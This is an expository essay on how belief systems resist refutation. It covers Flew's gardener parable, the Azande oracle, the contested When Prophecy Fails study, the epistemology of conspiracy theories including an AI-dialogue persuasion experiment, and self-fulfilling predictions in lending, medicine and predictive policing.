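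Many observations could have falsified the first claim, because an ordinary gardener would have been seen, heard or smelled. With each qualification, fewer observations could count against it. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications" and thought it happens to religious claims. People say that God loves us as a father loves his children. When a child dies of an inoperable cancer, they add that God's love is not like human love. Flew asked what would have to happen for them to conclude that God does not love us.

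The explorers in Flew's story could still test for an invisible gardener who pulls up weeds by comparing the clearing with others nearby, since a clearing that nobody tends should have more weeds. The claim that there is a gardener becomes empty only when the believer also refuses to say how the clearing would look without one. The philosopher Basil Mitchell replied to Flew that many religious believers do count suffering as evidence against God's love, but trust God enough not to treat it as decisive. Such a believer resembles a Newtonian who admitted that Mercury's orbit was a problem. Flew's criticism applies to someone who says that suffering does not count against God's love at all.

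### The poison oracle

As the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described them in 1937, the Azande of central Africa had no need to qualify their beliefs one step at a time, as Flew's believer does. They settled serious questions, such as who had bewitched a sick relative, by giving a poison called *benge* to a chicken. The questioner told the poison to kill the bird if the answer was yes and to spare it if the answer was no. He then gave poison to a second bird with the instructions reversed. The verdict was valid only if one bird died and the other lived.

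The second test makes the oracle easy to check. Suppose that the poison acts in the same way whatever anyone asks, and that each bird independently dies with probability *p*. The two results contradict each other if both birds die or both survive, which has the probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

On these assumptions, at least half of all double tests should fail. The Azande knew that the oracle sometimes contradicted itself. They explained that someone had gathered the wrong plant or broken a taboo, that the poison was too old, or that a witch or an angry ghost had interfered. Boudry notes that Evans-Pritchard called such explanations "secondary elaborations". Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande reasoned very well within their beliefs but had no other ideas with which to reason against them.

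Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used this account in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) to identify three sources of a belief system's stability:

- Circularity: believers answer each objection by relying on their other beliefs. A contradictory oracle is no problem for people who believe in witchcraft, and the oracle identifies the witches.
- A reserve of further explanations: the system can expand to cover almost any difficulty, as ancient astronomers added epicycles, or smaller circles, to the paths of the planets.
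- The suppression of rivals: a new theory needs many observations that support one another. If believers explain away each observation as it comes, the observations never accumulate, and the rival theory never gets started.

Polanyi claimed that science has all three. His example was Svante Arrhenius's 1887 theory of how salts and acids split into charged particles in water. It implied a law that fitted weak acids such as vinegar but not common salt. For more than thirty years, chemists called the exceptions "anomalies of strong electrolytes" and did not doubt that the law applied to those substances too.

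The example supports Polanyi on the first two points, and fits what Kuhn and Lakatos said about anomalies, but it supports him less on the third. Chemists measured the discrepancies and printed them in textbooks, so the evidence did accumulate. In 1923 Peter Debye and Erich Hückel used it to support a better theory, in which strong electrolytes split completely and their particles attract one another. By Evans-Pritchard's account, the Azande kept no such record. If they had recorded the result of every double test for a year, they could have compared the number of contradictions with the number expected by chance. Polanyi was right that scientists' ways of explaining away a single anomaly may be no better than those of the Azande, but with a record, other people can examine all the anomalies together.

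### The appeal of what nobody can test

Psychologists have asked whether people are drawn to some beliefs because nobody can test them. Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015), in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, proposed that such beliefs have "offensive" and "defensive" advantages, and ran four experiments. In the first two, religious participants held their beliefs with more conviction, and political partisans criticised their opponents more harshly, when the researchers presented the question as one evidence could not settle. In the third, religious participants faced with facts that threatened their beliefs gave reasons for their faith that were harder to test.

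In the fourth experiment, 174 Americans who supported or opposed same-sex marriage read supposed scientific findings about how the children of same-sex couples fare. The findings either agreed or disagreed with their position. The Psychologist reports that, on both sides of the debate, participants who read findings that agreed with them rated the issue as one for evidence to decide, while those who read findings that disagreed saw it as more a matter of opinion. *Why People "Fly from Facts"* (Campbell and Friesen, 2015) gives an everyday example of a parent who cites a study linking vaccines to autism, learns that the study is discredited, and replies that parents have a right to decide anyway.

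It isn't a mistake to regard same-sex marriage as a moral question, and parents may have such a right whatever vaccines do. The difference between the groups suggests evasion, because the importance of evidence to a question should not depend on which side the evidence favours. The experiment shows this only as an average across people and does not identify any individual as evasive. It also captures only a moment, and people might return to the evidence a week later. Rees (2014), in *Why are unfalsifiable beliefs so attractive?*, quotes the researchers as writing that motives such as self-worth and belonging had "temporarily trumped" accuracy.

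### When Prophecy Fails

Since 1956, psychologists have relied on *When Prophecy Fails*, by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, for evidence about longer periods. The book describes a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The three researchers and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to be believers. The researchers expected committed members who had one another's support to keep their faith when the prophecy failed, and to try harder to win converts.

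According to the book, Martin received a message early on the 21st that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and members who had avoided reporters now telephoned them. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with what one knows. Members could not undo the sacrifices they had made for the prophecy, but they could reduce the discomfort by persuading others that it had been true.

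*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to dispute almost every part of this account. The group had sought converts for months before December. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, had published her prophecy in a magazine, and the researchers' own notes describe him and others "pounding" five teenage visitors to accept that they would be saved. *When Prophecy Fails* also treats similar events differently. Martin's group spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a salesman in early December, which the book presents as part of a period with little recruiting. Martin spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant on 18 December, after a first saucer had failed to arrive, and the book presents this as an example of the new zeal.

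The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Members regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". When no saucer came, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He then came back and announced that his doubts were gone, and she wrote the message about the light only after this. The group soon broke up. Martin taught for decades afterwards, but nowhere in the 24 volumes of her teachings that her later followers compiled is there a defence of the prophecy or the message that replaced it.

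Kelly makes a strong case that the book is unreliable and that the failure did not start a lasting campaign for converts. The evidence that the members gave up their beliefs is more mixed. As evidence that Martin recanted, Kelly cites her telling a magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested to the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". In these remarks, both abandoned the original prediction but also reinterpreted it, much as Jehovah's Witnesses did with the return of Christ. Martin and Laughead also went on believing in messages from space.

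The findings of other studies fit Kelly's account better than Festinger's. Kelly cites research on a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses that found failed prophecies did not produce the expected recruiting and often reduced it. This weakens Festinger's claim about religious movements more than it weakens the theory of cognitive dissonance, which also rests on laboratory experiments. A commenter quoted by The Debrief likewise thinks the flaws in Festinger's study damage the theory less than Kelly believes.

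A post on the forum LessWrong, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, goes further and calls Kelly's critique somewhat self-defeating. If Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a bold prediction, saw it fail, and then campaigned for the theory anyway, just as the theory says believers do. The observation is clever, but it is poor evidence for cognitive dissonance, because nobody would have counted it against the theory if the three men had reported their failure honestly.

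### Do built-in defences help beliefs to spread?

Boudry and Braeckman think self-validating systems are common because their defences help them survive. People like to think of themselves as objective, so they seldom just ignore contrary evidence and instead look for a reason to dismiss it. A defence that follows from what they already believe gives them a reason that doesn't feel like an evasion. Such systems can develop without anyone designing them, because believers try out many explanations over time and pass on the ones that satisfy them, while beliefs without good defences die out. For example, a medium who accepts every scientific test will soon fail in public, so the mediums still practising tend to be those who sincerely believe that testing drives the spirits away.

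The experiments by Friesen and his colleagues support one step of this argument, since people did move towards untestable claims when facts threatened their beliefs. But such defences also have drawbacks. Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci (2014), in *What makes weird beliefs thrive?*, point out that people often see through an obvious defence, and that a belief gains no credibility from passing a test it couldn't fail. Self-validating systems also tend to split, because no evidence can settle disputes between rival versions. Psychoanalysis, for example, broke into hostile schools, and Freud's followers formed a secret committee to protect his doctrine. The three philosophers instead attribute much of pseudoscience's success to its intuitive appeal. Homeopathy, for example, fits a common feeling that like cures like.

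These additions make the explanation more realistic but also harder to refute. If a well-defended belief spreads, one can say its defences helped it, and if it dies out, one can say they were too burdensome or its appeal was too weak. To avoid this, a researcher would have to measure the defences before knowing which beliefs survive. The researcher could list all the groups that announced a date for the end of the world in some period, record which of them already had an explanation for a failed prediction, and count how many still existed ten years after the date. It would count against the theory if groups with a ready defence lasted no longer than others of similar size and age. It would also count against the theory if defences usually appeared only after a group had lasted for decades, since they would then be a result of survival rather than its cause.

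Existing studies can't settle whether failed prophecies usually destroy a group, because surviving groups are much easier to find. Boudry relied partly on a 1985 review by J. Gordon Melton, who held that such groups usually adapt by denying the failure. Kelly rechecked five groups that Melton had offered as examples of survival. Two had disintegrated at once, one had lost many of its members, and nobody could establish what became of another. If failed prophecies usually destroy a group, they select strongly for beliefs that can withstand them, as Boudry and Braeckman's argument requires. But it would also mean that a ready excuse often isn't enough to save a group, as with Martin's followers, who had an explanation within hours but did not stay together.

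An experiment could separate the effect of a theory's built-in defence from the effect of its appeal. Participants would all read the same invented theory, but only some would read a version that includes an explanation for its failures. They would then learn that one of its predictions had failed and describe the theory to someone else. If the version with the defence were no more likely to survive several retellings, Boudry and Braeckman's explanation would be much less plausible.

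## Conspiracy theories: when a cover-up explains the missing evidence

Conspiracy theories can explain missing or contrary evidence as the result of a cover-up, and sometimes that explanation is correct. Conspirators try to hide evidence and may plant false evidence. Finding nothing, or finding documents that point elsewhere, would count against most theories, but it is also what investigators should expect if the conspirators are competent. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes conspiracy theories suspect as a class or whether people have to judge each one separately.

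### Watergate and Iran-Contra

*Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) defined a conspiracy theory as an explanation of a historical event by the actions of a small group working in secret. On this definition, some conspiracy theories are true. After the 1972 break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, President Nixon's administration denied any involvement, but recordings from his office later showed that he had conspired. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, Colonel Oliver North and other officials sold weapons to Iran and secretly funded rebels in Nicaragua, which Congress had prohibited.

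Nixon and North both obstructed the people investigating them. Keeley pointed out that physicists don't have this problem, because neutrinos are hard to detect but don't try to hide. He concluded that falsifiability is a reasonable requirement only when no powerful people are trying to mislead the investigator. Anyone who had applied that requirement strictly to Watergate might have dropped the theory before the evidence came out.

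Watergate supports being patient with a theory more than it supports giving up falsifiability. If officials were behind the break-in, someone must have ordered it and someone must have paid the burglars, so investigators knew what kinds of evidence to look for. They had to tolerate early failures, as astronomers did with Newton's theory, but they did not need a theory that could survive every failure.

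Keeley also listed features of conspiracy theories that people should not believe. These theories contradict an official account, attribute bad motives to the conspirators, connect events that seem unrelated, concern well-guarded secrets, and rely on facts that the official account contradicts or leaves out. But the true theories about Watergate and Iran-Contra also had all these features, so Keeley looked for the fault in how a theory changes over time.

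Keeley's main example was the bombing that killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Some people claimed that agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had known about the plot, failed to stop it, and concealed their failure. At first, the theory required only the agents and their immediate superiors to lie. But the FBI investigated and reported no cover-up, so believers had to suppose that the FBI was lying too, and then that journalists were. Keeley thought the theory became less credible with each addition. Someone who keeps expanding the conspiracy in this way will eventually distrust the institutions that supply most of what anybody knows.

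A cover-up is harder to keep secret when more people are involved. As a rough calculation, suppose each of *n* people independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing the secret. The chance that they all keep it is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95 percent for 5 people, 37 percent for 100, and less than 1 percent for 500. Real conspirators are not independent, since the same threat may silence all of them, and it is often unclear whom to count. The physicist David Grimes counted everyone who worked for the major drug companies when he estimated that a medical conspiracy alleged by Andrew Wakefield, who is known for his discredited claim that a vaccine causes autism, would need at least 25,000 people. Wakefield replied that five people had been enough to falsify the data, but he left out anyone who knowingly protected those five afterwards.

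### The case against the whole class

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, reserves the term "conspiracy theory" for a particular way of believing in a conspiracy. The believer uses the conspiracy itself as a reason to dismiss any contrary evidence she could meet in normal circumstances. If C is the conspiracy and E is any such evidence, her confidence does not change:

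P(C | E) = P(C)

Someone may believe, for example, that acupuncture cures most diseases and that drug companies are hiding this. Her belief is a conspiracy theory in Napolitano's sense if she would keep it whatever happened, but not if she becomes less confident when acupuncture fails to cure her flu.

Napolitano argues that this way of believing is always irrational. By Bayes' rule, contrary evidence leaves a person's confidence unchanged only if she was already certain, or if the evidence was equally probable with and without the conspiracy. Nobody can reasonably be certain that a secret plot exists. Evidence can always be equally probable either way only if the theory is very vague. "Someone was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and is hiding the truth" fits almost any discovery, but it explains very little. A more specific theory holds that government officials planted an explosive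 called nano-thermite in the beams of the Twin Towers. If that were true, investigators would probably find plenty of residue, so not finding it counts against the theory.

She also considers Anna, who believes that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are concealing it. If Anna already had independent reasons to distrust doctors and journalists, she may reasonably give their claims little weight. But if she had no such reasons, and decides they are part of the plot only because they contradict her, she is protecting her belief. This distinction is useful, though a little too sharp. People sometimes learn that a source is unreliable because it contradicts something they have good reason to believe. Even then, Anna should become less confident in her theory as well as in the source, and Napolitano asks only that her confidence in the theory fall at least slightly.

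The philosopher Quassim Cassam similarly objects that believers treat missing evidence as a sign of the conspirators' skill and contrary evidence as a false trail, which makes their theories immune to refutation. Harris (2022) reports in *Conspiracy Theories, Populism, and Epistemic Autonomy* that Cassam also regards conspiracy theories as political propaganda. That may explain why people spread them, but propaganda can be true, so calling a theory propaganda doesn't settle whether to believe it.

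In *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, Boudry (2022) accepts that a cover-up is part of a conspiracy theory and not an ad hoc excuse. But he objects that conspirators can rarely hide everything. Most events leave many separate traces, and a few are usually enough to work out what happened. A burglar who wipes away his fingerprints may still leave footprints. A complicated plot leaves many more traces, and the conspirators have to remove each one separately.

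Al-Qaeda tried to hide its preparations for the attacks of September 2001, but the CIA and FBI together held enough information to work out the plot if they had shared it. By half past nine on the evening of the attacks, the CIA's director could tell the president who was responsible. Preparing the Twin Towers for demolition would have taken weeks and required dozens or even hundreds of people, yet nobody has produced a document or a confession.

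Missing evidence counts more heavily against a conspiracy theory as the search goes on. Soon after an event, investigators may have found nothing because they have hardly looked. After a long search, a believer must either accept that the lack of evidence counts against the theory or suppose that the investigators are part of the plot. But a larger plot should have left more traces, so the believer has to explain why nobody has found those either. Boudry's rule of thumb is to reject a theory once its defenders can save it only by making the conspirators "preternaturally intelligent and powerful". The rule is less reliable in dictatorships, where officials can silence witnesses more easily.

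Boudry admits that people know only about the conspiracies that somebody exposed. Others may have succeeded completely, so the historical record can't show how often plots fail. This weakens the claim that conspirators always get caught, but the possibility that some unknown plots succeeded is no evidence for a particular plot.

### Three meanings of "self-sealing"

Particularists are philosophers who hold that people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Hagen, in *Conspiracy Theories and the Failure of Intellectual Critique*, defends this view even for theories that accuse prominent people in Western democracies of appalling behaviour. One particularist reply to the critics is that they call conspiracy theories "self-sealing" without distinguishing three claims:

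- Believers resist contrary evidence to some degree.
- Believers resist all contrary evidence in practice, however implausible their excuses become.
- In principle, someone could always rescue the theory by adding another assumption.

Scientists also resist contrary evidence to some degree, often with good reason, and someone could in principle rescue any theory from it. Only total resistance in practice would be a serious fault, and the critics offer little beyond anecdotes to show that believers in conspiracy theories typically resist this way. On this view, the critics' case seems plausible only because they point to ordinary stubbornness but condemn believers for total resistance.

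The charge fits Cassam's argument fairly well, since he infers from the excuses believers can make that their theories are immune to refutation. It is only partly fair to Napolitano, who states that she means total resistance but also assumes that many people hold familiar theories, such as the faked Moon landing, in this way. Her main evidence is that arguing with such people is frustrating, and she concedes that only empirical research could establish how many of them fit her definition.

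The charge largely doesn't apply to Boudry's argument, because it concerns what a theory has to assume about the conspirators, not how stubborn its believers are. His claim that almost all popular conspiracy theories require conspirators with extraordinary powers is weaker. As he acknowledges, a Mafia plot to kill President Kennedy would have needed only a few people. He replies that such theories tend to grow as the years pass without proof, but someone still has to check whether a given theory has grown.

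He also argues that people can construct several rival conspiracy theories for any event that explain the evidence equally well. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 61 percent of Americans thought that Lee Harvey Oswald had not killed Kennedy alone. Thirteen percent suspected the Mafia, 13 percent the federal government, 7 percent the CIA and 5 percent Cuba. In a real conspiracy such as Watergate, separate lines of evidence usually point to the same people. Disagreement about the culprits is a reason for caution, but particularists rightly object that theories can be compatible with the same evidence without being equally credible. A Cuban plot and a CIA plot would require different people to have kept silent, and one may be much more probable than the other to begin with.

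But particularists underestimate how easy conspiracy theories are to rescue. An astronomer trying to save Newton's theory from Mercury's orbit had to suggest some matter that other astronomers could look for. A conspiracy theorist can explain any missing document by saying that someone destroyed it. Sometimes there is evidence for this. James Humes, who carried out Kennedy's autopsy, burned the first draft of his notes in his fireplace. He may have had an innocent reason, but a burned document is at least some evidence of concealment, whereas a document that nobody has found may never have existed.

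Last, Boudry argues that people invent conspiracy theories after every major event, whether or not there was a conspiracy, so the existence of such a theory is almost no evidence that it is true. This is correct, but by the same reasoning its existence is almost no evidence that it is false. Any initial doubt has to come from how improbable the alleged plot is, and that doubt cannot replace examining whatever evidence the believer offers.

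Particularism and its opposite, generalism, are closer than their labels suggest. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) came to doubt that the contrast between them describes the debate well, though Dentith and Tsapos (2024) defend the contrast in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*. Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, takes a middle position, identifying four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them. A particularist could use these features as a checklist, as long as nobody assumes in advance that a theory has them.

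### Glorious and desperate rescues

Michael Strevens called the rescue of Newton's theory by the discovery of Neptune "glorious" because astronomers had blamed the right assumption. In a "desperate" rescue, people keep the main theory and give up an assumption that had better support. Poth and Dolega (2022) apply this distinction to conspiracy theories in *Bayesian Belief Protection*.

Poth and Dolega count Watergate as a glorious rescue. The theory was that a conspiracy was behind the break-in, and the administration's denials counted against it only if officials were telling the truth. People who suspected a cover-up gave up that assumption, and the recordings later proved them right. Their example of a likely desperate rescue is the theory that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. A photograph shows Gates receiving a vaccine. A believer can reply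 that he bribed the nurse to inject salt water, but this means giving up a well-supported belief in the honesty of health workers.

Suppose someone gives each theory a probability of one half and updates it using Strevens's formula. If she thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that Nixon's officials would tell the truth about a conspiracy, their denial lowers the probability of the Nixon theory to about 44 percent. If she is 95 percent sure that the photograph would be genuine even if Gates had such a plan, the photograph lowers the probability of the Gates theory to about 5 percent.

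A committed believer can avoid this loss by insisting that a man who planned a pandemic would surely bribe a nurse. Poth and Dolega therefore say that starting probabilities should reflect how well each belief has done so far. Health workers have a long record of giving the injections they say they are giving, while the theory about Gates has gained little support. This requirement is sensible, but people may disagree about which record is relevant.

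Poth and Dolega leave some cases undecided, such as the claim that the CIA was involved in the spread of crack cocaine in American cities in the 1980s, through smugglers connected to the Nicaraguan rebels. They think the difference between glorious and desperate rescues of a theory is a matter of degree and often becomes clear only in the long run, since many of the glorious rescues in science may have looked desperate at the time. The CIA case may be hard to decide partly because it combines several claims. Officials could have ignored smuggling by their allies without having planned an epidemic, so evidence that they ignored it would not show that they planned one.

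Calling a rescue "glorious" or "desperate" also mixes the question of whether it was reasonable at the time with the question of whether it turned out to be right. A reporter in 1972 could compare the evidence for a conspiracy with the evidence that officials were honest, but could not know what the recordings would reveal. Le Verrier's search for Vulcan was a reasonable rescue that turned out to be wrong.

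### What happens when someone argues with believers

Whether conspiracy theories can resist all contrary evidence depends partly on how believers behave. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because the counterevidence was too general. Believers in the same theory often rely on different arguments, as MIT Sloan explains, so a critic who hasn't heard a particular believer's arguments won't be ready to answer them.

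In two experiments, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds by answering their particular arguments with facts. In the published results, which covered 2,190 believers, the conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20 percent on average. The effect was still present two months later, and it also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Nieman Lab quotes the finding that the method worked "even for people who strongly distrust AI".

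The 20 percent figure predates a correction. The study's public data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), has included correction files since September 2026, and its description now gives 2,044 believers in the main analyses. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to antisemitic theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Their team includes Costello, Pennycook and Rand, so this is not an independent replication.

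The results are good evidence against the view that believers in general ignore all contrary evidence. Participants could have dismissed the model as a tool of the conspirators, but on average they did not dismiss it completely. Still, a 20 percent fall would take someone only from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and she would remain more inclined to believe the theory than not. The average can also include people whose belief did not change at all.

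Napolitano could accept all this. By her definition, a belief can still be a conspiracy theory if evidence can lower the believer's confidence to a certain level but never below it, so one conversation that lowers confidence does not show that the belief falls outside the definition. Researchers would have to test whether further conversations, with new evidence, kept lowering confidence. Anyone whom evidence fully persuades was never a conspiracy theorist in her sense, so no experiment could show that such people respond fully to evidence. Experiments can only test her further assumption that many believers in familiar theories fit the definition.

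The experiments measured how people respond to arguments, which does not determine whether a theory is true. The model's success against a false theory depended on having reliable facts to cite. In the summer of 1972, a chatbot that relied on official statements might have talked people out of a true theory about Watergate.

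## Predictions that bring about their own confirmation

A prediction can change the evidence that would test it. People who act on the prediction may cause the event it describes, or may stop collecting the observations that would have shown it to be wrong. Either way, no failure appears that anyone would have to explain away. Blaming a cover-up for missing evidence, by contrast, changes only how people interpret the evidence.

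### A rumour about a sound bank

A self-fulfilling prophecy, as Merton (1948) defined it, starts as a false belief and leads people to act in ways that make it true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* gives the standard example, a hypothetical flourishing bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. Even a sound bank cannot repay everybody at once, so it fails when they all rush to withdraw their savings. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along, although the bank was sound when the rumour began. Predictions about Halley's comet cannot bring about their own confirmation in this way, because they do not affect its orbit.

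Merton was mainly interested in racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Many did, because they were shut out of other jobs and employers facing a strike would hire them. The unionists were right that Black workers broke strikes but wrong about why. Merton's evidence was that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. This is better evidence than any number of further strikes would have been, though unions may have first admitted Black workers in industries where relations were already good.

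In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the predicted event, after the oracle whose prophecy led Oedipus to kill his father. He suspected that psychoanalysts' expectations influenced what their patients told them. Freud had conceded that most of the dreams useful in an analysis might come from the analyst's suggestions, but denied that this made the results less reliable. Popper's worry about suggestion is separate from his complaint that psychoanalysis forbids nothing. A theory could forbid many dreams and still seem confirmed if the analyst's suggestions led patients to produce the permitted ones.

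### How much a fulfilled prediction proves

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, asks what the collapse of a bank shows about the theory that predicted it. Suppose an economist with a worthless theory publishes the prediction, and publication is enough to cause a run. The bank will then fail whether the theory H is true or false, so

P(collapse | H, published) = P(collapse | not-H, published) = 1

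The collapse is equally probable whether the theory is true or false, so it does not support the theory. It might have supported it strongly if the economist had not made the prediction public.

When a prediction makes an event more likely without guaranteeing it, its influence can strengthen, weaken or reverse the evidence that the event provides. In Kopec's example, three voters, A, B and C, each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst believes that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, X wins with probability 3/4 if the analyst is right about A and 1/4 if not, so a victory for X is three times as probable if the analyst is right. If the announcement persuades B to vote for X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and the victory is only twice as probable if the analyst is right. But suppose the announcement affects B and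 C only if they learn that A has chosen Y, in which case both vote for X. X is then certain to win if the analyst is wrong about A, and the victory is evidence against the analyst's hypothesis. A researcher therefore can't correct for a prediction's influence without knowing how people responded to it.

### Loans that nobody makes

A prediction can also prevent contrary evidence from appearing by changing only the behaviour of the person collecting the data. Suppose a lender approves applicants only if a statistical model gives them at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. The model is right about most applicants but much too pessimistic about a small group, perhaps recent immigrants.

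| | Most applicants | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| True repayment rate | 95% | 90% |
| Model's estimate | 95% | 70% |
| Loans made | 9,000 | 0 |
| Repayments observed | 8,550 | none |

At the end of the year, 95 percent of borrowers have repaid, as predicted. The lender can retrain the model on new data every year without correcting the mistake, because the data include nobody from the small group. As a result, 900 people who would have repaid cannot borrow. If the model had made the opposite mistake, estimating 90 percent for a group whose true rate was 70, the lender would have made 1,000 loans and seen 300 defaults instead of the 100 it expected. When outcomes are observed only for the people selected, estimates that are too optimistic therefore tend to be corrected, while those that are too pessimistic tend to persist.

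The lender Monedo approved some applicants in Spain at random to learn how people it normally refused would repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 39 percent of the 39,579 loans Monedo had accepted in the normal way went bad (the borrower fell at least three months behind). Nobody knew how the 18,047 applicants it had refused would have done. Among the 1,967 people approved at random, 66 percent of loans went bad. Since this sample represents all applicants, those whom Monedo would normally have refused must have done even worse on average. Its model was right that they were riskier as a whole, though it may still have been wrong about particular groups among them.

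Testing a model only on accepted loans also gives a misleading picture of its accuracy. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, data from accepted loans suggested that 1.4 percent of new approvals would go bad, when the true figure was about 21 percent. They got much closer by including refused applicants in the evaluation and assigning them outcomes at random, using the probabilities from an earlier model. This helps when the earlier model is roughly right, but in the example of the small group it would reuse the mistaken estimate of 70 percent.

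### The best fit to its own results

The refused applicants' finances did not depend on the model, but some predictions change the outcome as well. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions "performative" when they influence what they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss, or error, on a case Z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

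θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

No other model would fit the data produced by using θ* better than θ* does. A performatively *optimal* model has the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce, so Z is drawn from D(θ) rather than D(θ*).

A small example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a bank predicts a single default rate, q, for a group of similar borrowers and charges more interest the higher q is. Their actual default rate is

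0.04 + 0.8q

If the bank starts by predicting no defaults, it charges little interest and 4 percent of borrowers default. It then retrains the model, predicts 4 percent and raises the interest rate, and 7.2 percent default. The next rounds give 9.8 and 11.8 percent, and the default rate keeps climbing towards 20 percent. It settles there because a prediction of 20 percent produces defaults of exactly 20 percent. The model is now stable and perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates match the observed ones, but four fifths of the defaults are due to the extra interest. The original prediction of no defaults was more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.04 compared with 0.16, because it was only slightly wrong and left the borrowers much easier to predict.

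Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together, so a gap as large as the bank's requires data that respond strongly to the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) does not assume that the data respond smoothly, and gives a method for finding stable mixtures, in which an institution chooses at random among several models. These results guarantee a good fit to the data, but the bank had both a good fit and many avoidable defaults.

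Minimising error is not a safe goal either. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends partly on the model's forecast. For one choice of numbers, the stable model gives heads a 77 percent probability, which is correct. The optimal model forecasts 90 percent when the true probability is 80 percent. Its average error is still lower, because its forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so more predictable. A company that judged its models only by their accuracy would have a reason to make its customers more predictable.

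### An accurate model that harms patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped.

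Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 percent survive six months with treatment and 20 percent without it. For slow-growing tumours the figure is 70 percent either way. A common measure of a model's accuracy is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half. When the hospital treated everyone, the model's AUC was 0.65. After the change it is 0.75, because the patients with the worst forecasts now do even worse. A calibration check would at first show a discrepancy, since the model predicts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent survive. Once the hospital retrains the model on the new outcomes, that discrepancy disappears too.

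A model's predictions can become less accurate because doctors are using them to help patients. If doctors give an effective drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, many of the predicted heart attacks will not happen. A hospital that withdrew the model because its accuracy fell would lose a useful tool. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for their decisions.

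### Sending police where police have found crime

In predictive policing, a department uses past crime records to decide where to patrol, then adds what the patrols find to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a simplified version with one officer and two districts. Each day, the officer chooses a district at random, with probabilities proportional to the crimes recorded there so far. If a visit has a 10 percent chance of uncovering a crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, the officer eventually visits the second almost exclusively. If the two rates are equal, the split between districts settles at a level that depends on the starting records and early luck, so the department can't tell from the records that the rates are the same.

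They then used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, to simulate patrols split between the two districts with the most recorded incidents. The district with the most should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but it received 100 percent when the simulation counted only crimes that patrols discovered. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. Discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visited corrected the error. If officers go to one district on 90 percent of days, the department ignores 90 percent of the crimes they find there and 10 percent of those they find in the other.

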